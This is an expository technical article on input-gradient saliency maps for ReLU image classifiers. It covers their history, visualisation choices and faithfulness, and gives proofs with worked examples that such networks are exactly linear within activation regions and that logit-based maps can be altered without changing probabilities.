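# Input gradients of ReLU networks: what they report exactly and why people find them hard to read

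## What a gradient map is and what it is meant to explain

A gradient map is a picture of how strongly a neural network's score for one class would respond to a small change in each pixel of one image. Much of the literature calls it a saliency map or a sensitivity map. Researchers devised it to explain individual decisions of image classifiers, and at least one current course text, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), still presents it that way. It describes the bright pixels as the ones the network is "looking at" and warns that raw maps tend to be noisy. For networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the numbers behind the map are exact in a provable sense. But most people who look at a map see speckle, and they seldom learn from it why the network gave its answer.

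### From pixels to scores

An image classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a list of scores. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, a common size for such networks, has a red, a green and a blue value at each of its 50,176 pixels, which makes 150,528 input numbers. The classifier returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A final formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one. With $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$,

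$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)},$$

where the sum runs over all the classes.

The network computes the logits from the pixels through layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies the ReLU rule, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Without the ReLUs, the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The ReLUs allow different images to switch on different units, which lets the network compute far more complicated functions.

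### The gradient and the backward pass

The derivative of a logit with respect to one input number is the rate at which the logit changes when only that number changes. The input gradient is the list of these derivatives for all 150,528 input numbers. One could estimate them by changing each number slightly in turn and rerunning the network, but a single backward pass from the output to the input computes them all.

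A network with two pixels is enough to show how. Let the pixel values be $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and let the network be

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad S = 3h_1 + 5h_2 + 1.$$

The total inside $h_1$ is 1.2, so that unit is on. The total inside $h_2$ is −0.4, so that unit is off and outputs zero. The logit is 4.6. The backward pass starts with the logit's derivatives, which are 3 with respect to $h_1$ and 5 with respect to $h_2$. At each ReLU, it keeps the derivative if the unit is on and replaces it with zero if the unit is off, so the 3 stays and the 5 becomes 0. It then multiplies by the weights that lead back to the pixels, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 for $x_1$ and 3 × (−1) = −3 for $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the logit from 4.60 to 4.66, which matches the derivative of 6.

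Those two numbers hold only while the same set of units is on. If $x_2$ rises to 1.0, $h_2$ switches on and the gradient becomes $(1, 2)$, so increasing the second pixel now raises the score instead of lowering it.

It also matters which output one differentiates. For the probability, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right).$$

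The gradient of the probability thus mixes in the gradients of all the other classes' logits. It also shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches one, so the probability may be almost flat at an image where the logit is still steep.

### Where the method came from

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted to know which features had most influenced a classifier's label for a single case. Most methods at the time ranked features for a whole dataset. The paper defines an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a class probability at that single case. For the probability of the positive class, the sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly.

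None of their classifiers was a ReLU network, and their most convincing example used chemical compounds rather than images. They trained a model to predict which compounds cause mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as the input, and computed the gradient for 4,512 test compounds. When they ranked the 142 features by average gradient, nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic were near the top. The five known to counteract toxicity were near the bottom, with an average rank of 138. The gradients also reflected a known exception. The epoxide substructure usually makes a compound mutagenic, but not if the compound is a steroid, and in steroids its gradient was just below zero. This is good evidence that gradients can inform an expert, but every input in this example has a name and a chemical meaning, unlike the green value of one pixel.

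Baehrens and colleagues claimed that a gradient explanation "follows the given model precisely by definition", which is true when the gradient comes from the model itself. For some classifiers, they used the gradient of a smooth surrogate instead. For example, the support vector machine they trained to tell handwritten twos from eights gave no probability to differentiate, so they fitted a surrogate, which disagreed with the original on 2% of the test digits. Baehrens and colleagues also acknowledged that the gradient is zero wherever the probability peaks, and that the method offers no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat.

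Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They argued that when the score is a weighted sum of pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Near any one image, a weighted sum also approximates the score of a deep network, and the weights of that approximation are the input gradient. They differentiated the logit, with the stated aim of ranking an image's pixels by their influence on it.

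They also expected the high-ranking pixels to coincide with the object, and tested this in a public competition on locating objects. Their method had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on marked object locations, had an error of 29.9%, while their own entry from the year before, also trained on locations, had 50.0%. So the gradient does carry information about where objects are. However, the pipeline used the map only to seed a second program that extended the marked area by colour, and locating an object correctly does not explain why the network chose its label.

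Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found a weakness in the argument from weighted sums. If a classifier is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same list of weights for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one. They thought that deep networks reduce this problem without removing it, and that it could explain why gradient maps respond strongly in parts of an image that seem irrelevant. The objection is hard to answer because a gradient shows which small changes to the image would move the score, which is different from showing what in the image produced it.

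The method still has a place in the field's history. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see similarities between the early discussions of saliency maps and later debates over whether attention weights explain a language model's output.

### Turning the gradient into a picture

A gradient has three signed numbers per pixel, which can be any size, while a greyscale picture has one shade per pixel, between black and white. Whoever draws the map has to choose how to convert the three numbers into one shade, and every choice loses some information.

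*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier et al., 2024) compares four ways of merging the color channels of a gradient map. For a pixel whose gradient is +4 for red, −5 for green and +1 for blue, the four methods give completely different results.

| Merging rule | Result for (+4, −5, +1) | What the picture hides |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 5 | The sign, and the other two channels |
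| Mean | 0 | Strong effects that cancel |
| Largest value | 4 | The stronger negative effect |
| Root of the mean square | 3.7 | The sign |

Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value. *A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) reports that almost every later paper has done the same, and concedes that the choice may seem arbitrary.

Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the images. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball. The gradient would be positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright background. Because the sign can differ in this way between images of the same kind of object, Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for varied photographs. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, because a positive gradient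 means the same thing in each image.

A map of absolute gradients drops the sign, so a reader cannot tell whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the class score. Llorente and colleagues blackened pixels in the order in which the map ranked them and tracked how many predictions survived. For a small network and a standard set of tiny photographs, the area under the resulting curve was 0.23 when they ranked pixels by absolute gradient and 0.14 when they used only positive gradients. The lower area means that blackening the pixels ranked by positive gradient did more damage to the predictions. The test favours positive gradients, though, because blackening a pixel lowers its value, and a positive gradient marks a pixel where lowering the value should reduce the score.

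If each map is scaled so that its own maximum is white, two maps look equally strong even when the gradients in one are a hundred times larger. Tětková and colleagues therefore recommend using one scale for a whole set of maps. Rescaling a signed map to run from black to white makes pixels with zero gradient grey, and Llorente and colleagues point out that these pixels then look as if they mattered.

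Clipping caps extreme gradient values before the map is displayed. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have gradients far above the average, and that without a cap the rest of the map may look almost entirely black. They cap values at the 99th percentile. On a 224 by 224 map, this makes about 500 pixels equally white, so the reader can't see whether one of them had a much larger gradient than the others.

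Some authors also multiply the gradient by the image. For a weighted sum this makes sense, since weight times pixel value is what the pixel adds to the score. But the map then shows this product instead of the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black has the value zero, a black pixel is always zero in the map, even when the object is a black ball, and that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none. Some of the sharpness of such maps may simply come from the photograph.

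No setting is best for every application. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reports that its own processing did well on tests that remove pixels but badly on a task that needed signed values, and it recommends choosing the processing to suit the application. A gradient map is hard to interpret if its merging rule, scale and cap aren't given.

### Faithful and readable

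People who read a map draw claims from it, for instance that some pixels affect the score more than others. The map is faithful if those claims are true of a stated function. The function needs to be stated because it could be the logit, the probability, a surrogate or even an average. The maps that Simonyan and colleagues published, for example, combined ten gradients, from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

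Whether a gradient is faithful also depends on the range of changes considered. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how the network will respond, and measure its faithfulness by its prediction error. On that view, a gradient can be perfect for tiny changes to an image and poor for large ones, such as covering up the object. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set a higher standard, under which a faithful explanation accurately describes the reasoning process behind a prediction. They doubt that any method will ever strictly meet this standard, and call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. An exact derivative doesn't contradict them, because it gives only the slope at one point, which is much less than an account of a reasoning process.

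A map is readable if it lets a person correctly answer a stated question about the network's decision. This is separate from whether the map is correct. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives an everyday example of a sound answer that is of little use. A doctoral student asks her adviser where to submit a paper, and the adviser names one conference. The advice may be right, but it gives the student nothing to combine with her own knowledge. The adviser's answer contains too little information, while a gradient contains too many numbers. Lipton argues that even a plain weighted sum stops being transparent when it has too many terms for a person to work through in reasonable time. At one weight per second, 150,528 weights would take almost 42 hours.

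Readability also depends on who is reading and why. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses for explanations, including learning to predict future decisions, checking someone's understanding and assigning blame. A map could serve one of these uses and be useless for another. The grain inspectors in the study by Tětková and colleagues usually judge a kernel as a whole, and may reject it because all of it looks unhealthy. A scatter of bright pixels does not describe the kernel as a whole, and the researchers warn that this sort of mismatch may lead people to dismiss a correct explanation as nonsense.

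A convincing look also does not make a map readable or faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions with them. The maps are readable as a sign of whether an answer is right, but they are all unfaithful because they misstate what the classifier relied on. Human approval therefore cannot test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

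The speckle in gradient maps has no settled explanation. Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the scattered pixels might be central to how a network decides, or that the raw gradient might be a poor measure of importance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called it uncertain whether the noise reflects something the model has learned or a limitation of the method.

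Five kinds of evidence can help show what gradient maps report and why people find them hard to read. A proof can establish what the gradient equals for every network that meets its assumptions, but not that a person understands a picture. Measurements on trained networks show how the gradient behaves in practice, such as how little an image has to change before the gradient does, but the results are only known to hold for the networks measured. Researchers can also build datasets where they place the informative feature themselves, then check whether the map marks it. However, these images are artificial, and a network may make good use of a pixel that carries no information about the class by itself. Experiments that smooth the gradient or retrain the network can reveal what causes the speckle in the map, as long as researchers keep track of which function's gradient the cleaner picture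 shows. Only studies with people can measure readability, but testing whether a map is faithful to the network still requires the other methods.

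## Proof: a ReLU network is exactly linear around each input

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient to approximate a deep network's score near a given image as a weighted sum of the pixels. For a ReLU network, this approximation is exact for every change to the image that doesn't switch any unit on or off. The proof uses little more than matrix multiplication, and the result can be checked on a network with two inputs.

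### Freezing the switches

Let $x$ be the list of input numbers. Each layer multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by a matrix of weights $W_\ell$ and adds a list of constants $b_\ell$, its biases. This produces one total per unit, the unit's pre-activation, to which the unit then applies the ReLU rule:

$$z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

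After the last hidden layer, the score is one more weighted sum, $s(x) = w^\top h_L + c$.

In effect, the ReLU rule multiplies each pre-activation by 1 or by 0. These multipliers fit into a diagonal matrix $D_\ell$, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, which allows us to write $h_\ell = D_\ell z_\ell$. Together, the matrices $D_1, \dots, D_L$ record the activation pattern. For two hidden layers, putting each equation into the next gives

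$$s(x) = w^\top D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + c = \underbrace{w^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1}_{a^\top}\, x + \underbrace{w^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + w^\top D_2 b_2 + c}_{b}.$$

The list $a$ holds the local weights, one per input, and the local bias $b$ is a single number. Each further layer adds another $D$ and $W$ to the product. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the formula for any depth.

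This does not yet prove that the network is linear around $x$, because the matrices $D_\ell$ depend on $x$. *SpecXAI* (Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2023) points out that any activation function can be written as a multiplier that depends on the input. For a smooth function, the multiplier generally changes whenever the input does, but for a ReLU it stays at 0 or 1 until the pre-activation crosses zero.

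Suppose that no pre-activation at $x$ is exactly zero. Pre-activations change continuously with the input, so there is some distance around $x$ within which none of them reaches zero. Within that distance the matrices $D_\ell$ stay the same, and so do $a$ and $b$. For any change $\delta$ that small,

$$s(x+\delta) = a\cdot(x+\delta) + b = s(x) + a\cdot\delta.$$

If only input $i$ changes, by an amount $t$, the score changes by exactly $t\,a_i$, so $a_i$ is the derivative of the score with respect to that input. The local weights are therefore the input gradient. The backward pass computes the same product, starting from the score.

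Druc and colleagues give two ways to find the local bias. One is to subtract $a \cdot x$ from the score. The other is to multiply every bias in the network by the score's derivative with respect to that bias and add up the results.

### A network with two inputs

Take the network

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2),$$
$$s = 2h_1 - h_2 + 3h_3.$$

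At the input $(2, 1)$ the pre-activations are 2, 1 and −1. The first two units are on and the third is off, so the score is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The local weights are

$$a^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the first unit has a bias, −1, and the score's derivative with respect to it is 2, so $b = 2 \times (-1) = -2$. Subtraction also gives 3 − (1 × 2 + 3 × 1) = −2.

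Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute the local weights and bias without a backward pass. They hold every unit in its current state, which turns the network into a weighted sum plus a constant, and then feed it artificial inputs. With the first two units held on and the third held off, the input $(0,0)$ gives −2, which is the local bias. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give −1 and 1, and subtracting the bias from each gives the local weights, 1 and 3. The real network, whose units can switch, gives $(0,0)$ a score of 0, so the local bias at $(2,1)$ is not the score of a blank image.

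If both inputs move by 0.3, to $(1.7, 1.3)$, the pre-activations become 2, 0.4 and −0.4, so the pattern is unchanged. The local function predicts 1.7 + 3 × 1.3 − 2 = 3.6, which exactly matches the network's output, 2 × 2 − 0.4 = 3.6.

At $(1,2)$ the pre-activations are 2, −1 and 1, so the second unit has switched off and the third has switched on. The old weights from $(2,1)$ would give 1 + 6 − 2 = 5, but the score is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. The local weights at $(1,2)$ are $(-1, 5)$, so raising $x_1$ lowers the score there, although it increases the score at $(2,1)$.

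### The same weights as a sum over paths

Multiplying out the matrices entry by entry turns each local weight into a sum over paths. A path starts at one input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the score. It counts only if every unit on it is on, and it then contributes the product of the weights along it:

$$a_i = \sum_{\text{active paths } p \text{ from input } i} \;\; \prod_{\text{weights } v \text{ on } p} v.$$

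At $(2,1)$, the path from $x_1$ through $h_1$ contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the path through $h_2$ contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, for a total of 1. The two active paths from $x_2$ contribute 2 and 1, for a total of 3. Biases also have paths, which start at a unit instead of an input. The only one that matters here runs from the first unit's bias to the score and contributes −1 × 2 = −2. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) write out the full sum, including biases, in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*.

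Summing over paths is an impractical way to compute a gradient, because even a small fully connected network with three hidden layers of 64 units has 262,144 paths from each input to each score. But the sum shows that a local weight is a net total, which can be near zero either because all the active paths are weak or because strong ones cancel.

Lim and colleagues give an example of complete cancellation in another network with two inputs. At the input $(1,4)$, one active path contributes +1 to the weight of $x_2$ and another contributes −1, so $x_2$ does not appear in the local function, $5 - 2x_1$. They consider the sum of the paths inconsistent as an explanation because the paths can support different classes, and they propose showing the linear function of selected paths instead. In this example they select a path whose function is $-x_1 + x_2$. This function increases with $x_2$, but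 the network's score is 3 at both $(1,4)$ and $(1, 4.1)$. The selected path's function correctly describes one part of the calculation, but it is a surrogate for the function that produces the score.

### Why the regions are polytopes

In the first layer, each unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The points where it equals zero form a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. This hyperplane divides the input space into two half-spaces, with the unit on in one and off in the other.

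Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's pre-activations are also weighted sums of the inputs plus constants, so each unit in that layer adds another half-space. The same argument applies to every later layer. The inputs that share an activation pattern are those that lie in all of these half-spaces, one per hidden unit. They form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, which may extend infinitely.

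The worked network has two such lines, $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = x_2$. The second line belongs to both $h_2$ and $h_3$, because their pre-activations are each other's negatives. The two lines cut the plane into four regions.

| Region | Units on | Local weights | Local bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2>1$ and $x_1>x_2$ | $h_1, h_2$ | (1, 3) | −2 |
| $x_1+x_2>1$ and $x_1<x_2$ | $h_1, h_3$ | (−1, 5) | −2 |
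| $x_1+x_2<1$ and $x_1>x_2$ | $h_2$ | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| $x_1+x_2<1$ and $x_1<x_2$ | $h_3$ | (−3, 3) | 0 |

Three units have eight conceivable on/off patterns, but no input can switch on both $h_2$ and $h_3$. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that some patterns never occur in its own toy network either.

Because the set of inputs that share an activation pattern is convex, if two images have the same pattern, so does every image on the straight line between them. The local weights then account for the whole difference between the two scores. One can therefore check whether a gradient explains a particular change by comparing the patterns before and after it.

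Lee and colleagues extend this check to many changes at once. For $D$ inputs, the changes whose absolute values sum to at most a fixed limit form a shape with $2D$ corners. If every corner has the original pattern, so does every point inside. For a photograph with 150,528 input numbers, this requires testing 301,056 altered images. If the limit applies to each input separately, the shape is a box with $2^D$ corners, which is far too many to test.

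Papers define linear regions in different ways. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six common definitions that are not equivalent. Its example, a network with six hidden units that computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$, has three, four, five or seven regions, depending on the definition. The output always equals 0, $-x$ or $-y$, so there are three regions if each formula counts as one. There can be more if regions are counted by activation pattern, because more than one pattern can lead to the same formula, and some patterns occur only along a line.

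Regions defined by activation pattern are always convex. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, warn that regions defined by the function alone need not be. In the six-unit network, the inputs where the output is $-y$ form a non-convex area, which the activation patterns divide into convex pieces.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

How far can an input move before its local weights stop applying? Consider one unit with pre-activation $z$, and let $v$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the inputs. Inside the region, a change $\delta$ takes the pre-activation from $z$ to $z + v\cdot\delta$. The unit switches when this reaches zero, which requires $v\cdot\delta = -z$. The size of $v\cdot\delta$ can never exceed $\|v\|\,\|\delta\|$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so $\delta$ must have a length of at least $|z|/\|v\|$. The change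 $\delta = -z\,v/\|v\|^2$ has exactly that length and does reach zero. The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest such value over all hidden units:

$$d(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|}.$$

At $(2,1)$, the distance to the boundary is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 for the first unit and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for the second and third. The nearest boundary is therefore 0.71 away, at $(1.5, 1.5)$. The step to $(1.7, 1.3)$ had a length of 0.42 and stayed inside the region. The step to $(1,2)$ had a length of 1.41 and crossed the boundary.

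Any step shorter than this distance is safe in every direction, and a longer step may also be safe if it leads away from the boundary. At $(4,1)$, two units from $(2,1)$, the old weights give 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, which matches the actual score.

Croce and colleagues also prove the formula for other ways of measuring a change. If we measure a change by the largest amount it moves any single input, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This gives a limit of 0.5 at $(2,1)$.

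In networks with more than one hidden layer, the gradient of a deeper unit's pre-activation depends on which earlier units are on, so it is only valid in the current region. Hanin and Rolnick describe the boundaries of deeper units as "bent hyperplanes", which are flat until they meet the boundary of an earlier unit, where they can change direction. For a deeper unit, the ratio in the formula therefore measures the distance to the flat extension of its boundary, which may not be where the unit switches.

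Adding a second-layer unit with pre-activation $s - 9$ to the worked network shows the effect. At $(2,1)$ the unit's pre-activation is −6 and its gradient is $(1,3)$, so the formula puts its nearest switching point at $(2.6, 2.8)$, a distance of 6/√10 ≈ 1.90. But that point is on the other side of the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the unit's gradient is $(-1,5)$, and its pre-activation at that point is 0.4 instead of zero. The unit actually switches closer to $(2,1)$, at about $(1.69, 2.54)$, a distance of 1.57. The minimum over all the units is still correct at 0.71, because no unit switches before the input reaches the first boundary and every gradient in the formula is valid up to that point.

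If all the units feeding a deeper unit are off, the deeper unit's pre-activation is constant within the region and its gradient is zero, so one has to leave it out of the minimum. Crossing a boundary also does not always change the local weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the example of an entire layer that is off, in which case earlier units can switch without affecting the score.

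For this reason, Lee and colleagues treat the formula as a lower bound on how far the input can move before the gradient changes. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, call it exact. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hanin and Rolnick prove in their paper on activation patterns that, except for special settings of the weights, most activation regions have different gradients.

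### Which layers preserve the result

The proof works for any layer that becomes a weighted sum plus a constant once a finite number of switches are fixed. Convolutional layers add no new switches. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which Druc and colleagues write as one large matrix with many repeated entries. Average pooling is also a weighted sum. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which adds one linear function to another.

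Max-pooling outputs the largest of a small group of values. As long as the same member of the group is largest, the layer just copies that member, which is the same as multiplying by a matrix with a single 1 in each row. The activation pattern must then also record which member is largest, and every comparison between two members adds a half-space. The regions are still convex polytopes, but the distance formula must include, for each comparison, the difference between the two values divided by the norm of that difference's gradient. Lee and colleagues' method does not immediately extend to these comparisons, and they suggest using average pooling or convolutions with larger steps instead.

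A leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small number such as 0.01 instead of zero. The derivation stays the same except that 0.01 replaces the zeros in $D_\ell$, so every path contributes at least a little. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the regions are convex for any piecewise linear activation function.

Batch normalisation rescales each pre-activation using a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. During training, both come from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others and is not a weighted sum of its own pixels. At test time they are fixed numbers, and the layer computes

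$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,z + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. This is a multiplication and an addition, which one can merge into the weights and biases of the layer before. Anyone who draws a gradient map should therefore switch the network to test mode first. Otherwise the map shows the gradient of a different function.

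The result covers logits and differences between logits but not probabilities, because the softmax is not piecewise linear. It also does not cover networks with attention layers or smooth activation functions such as GELU.

### What software returns at a kink

If a pre-activation is exactly zero, the input lies on a boundary, and the score usually has a kink there instead of a single gradient. The ReLU's slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, explains that any number from 0 to 1 is a subgradient at zero, meaning that a line with that slope touches the ReLU's graph at zero and never rises above the graph.

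Software has to pick a value for ReLU's derivative at 0. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three common libraries for computing gradients, all use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021). *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) notes that PyTorch and TensorFlow return this 0 instead of an error, so the user gets no warning.

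In the worked network, this choice produces weights that belong to neither of the neighbouring regions. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, the pre-activations of $h_2$ and $h_3$ are both zero, so the software treats both units as off. Only the paths through $h_1$ remain, and they give a gradient of $(2,2)$. The regions on either side have weights of $(1,3)$ and $(-1,5)$, and $(2,2)$ is not a weighted average of the two. Raising or lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 increases the score from 4 to 4.1, but the reported gradient predicts 4.2 when $x_1$ is raised and 3.8 when it is lowered.

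The reported gradient is correct along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where $h_2$ and $h_3$ are both off. The inputs on that line with $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ have their own activation pattern, and their region has no width.

The gradient that the software returns also depends on how the program computes the score. Since $h_2 = (x_1 - x_2) + h_3$ for every input, the same score can be written as $s = 2h_1 - x_1 + x_2 + 2h_3$, but at $(1.5,1.5)$ the software would now return $(1,3)$. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) shows this problem in PyTorch with two programs that both find the largest of four numbers. The difference between their results is always zero, but PyTorch returns a non-zero derivative for it at some inputs.

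In exact arithmetic, an input chosen at random from a continuous range would almost never land on a kink. But computers round numbers, which can turn a very small pre-activation into an exact zero. To test how often this matters, Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. They tested each set on all of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared the derivatives computed with a slope of 0 at the kink to those computed with a slope of 1. With 32-bit numbers, the usual default, the derivatives differed somewhere in the dataset for 40% of the sets of weights. They differed for all of the sets with 16-bit numbers and for none with 64-bit numbers.

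They measured derivatives with respect to the weights, but the backward pass to the pixels goes through the same ReLUs. A single case anywhere in the dataset was enough to count toward the 40%, so the figure is not the share of images affected. Bertoin and colleagues describe the affected batches of images as rare, even with 32-bit numbers. Exact zeros can also occur without rounding. If black has the value zero, a first-layer convolutional unit without a bias has a pre-activation of exactly zero on any all-black patch.

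### How far the proof reaches

Within one region, the local weights $a$ and the local bias $b$ give the exact score for every input, so any claim about how the score responds to the inputs there can be checked against $a\cdot x + b$. However, the proof doesn't guarantee a minimum size for a region, and in trained networks the regions are usually very small.

The smallest change that alters a classifier's answer may take the input outside its linear region. The answer changes when another class's logit overtakes the highest one. Inside the region, the difference between the highest logit and each other logit is a linear function of the input, so one can calculate the distance from the input to where that difference reaches zero. Croce and colleagues prove that if the smallest of these distances is no greater than the distance to the region's boundary, it is exactly the size of the smallest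 change that alters the answer. If it is greater, the proof guarantees only that no change smaller than the distance to the boundary alters the answer.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) shows that in the second case the gradient may be perpendicular to an extension of a piece of the decision boundary, at a place where the network doesn't switch classes. Suppose the worked network changed its answer whenever $s$ rose above 9. The local weights at $(2,1)$ would point towards $(2.6, 2.8)$, which raises both inputs. The smallest change that actually reaches 9 leads to about $(1.69, 2.54)$, which lowers $x_1$.

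You can find the local function at one image with a forward pass and a backward pass, but you can't tell from it how many other regions there are. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting all the regions is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no method can do it in a reasonable time for every network unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

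## Proof: what the local weights leave undetermined

The local weights at an image give the exact slope of one score at that image. They don't show whether that score is the right one to study, and they leave out the constant that sets its level. Short calculations show these gaps and several others, most of which already appear in the two-input network above.

### The choice of score

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit of the class they wanted to explain, and this is still common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the inputs, take the function to be explained to be a logit whenever there are several classes. But a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on them, even if that amount varies from image to image.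 For any function $g(x)$,

$$\frac{\exp(S_c+g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k+g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp(S_c)}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp(S_k)} = P_c.$$

The gradient of each logit, however, changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that anyone who can choose $g$ can therefore change a logit's gradient map at will without altering any probability. They conclude that a logit's gradient is meaningless on its own.

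Suppose the worked network's score $s$ is the logit of class A, and class B has a constant logit of 2. At $(2,1)$, A's logit is 3, its local weights are $(1,3)$ and its probability is 73%. Now add $g = -x_1 - 3x_2$ to both logits. A's weights become $(0,0)$, so its map is blank, and B's weights change from $(0,0)$ to $(-1,-3)$. The probabilities don't change at this or any other input. The proof still holds, since the altered classifier is a ReLU network and each map correctly describes its own logit, but the classifier's answer depends on both logits.

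Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made this kind of change to VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. They then drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. The heat maps for the logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The heat maps for the probabilities didn't change. Further training would not remove the extra term, because the term doesn't affect the training loss. Lerma and Lucas show only a few images, but the algebra is the same for every image and for gradients at the pixels.

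This matters even for networks that no one has tampered with. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), also by Lerma and Lucas, considers an input that raises every logit at the same rate. Such an input has no effect on the probabilities, but its value in a logit map can be arbitrarily large.

The simplest remedy is to differentiate the difference between two logits, because $g$ cancels. In the example, the gradient of $S_A - S_B$ is $(1,3)$ both before and after the change. The logarithm of the probability also works:

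$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k = \sum_k P_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k).$$

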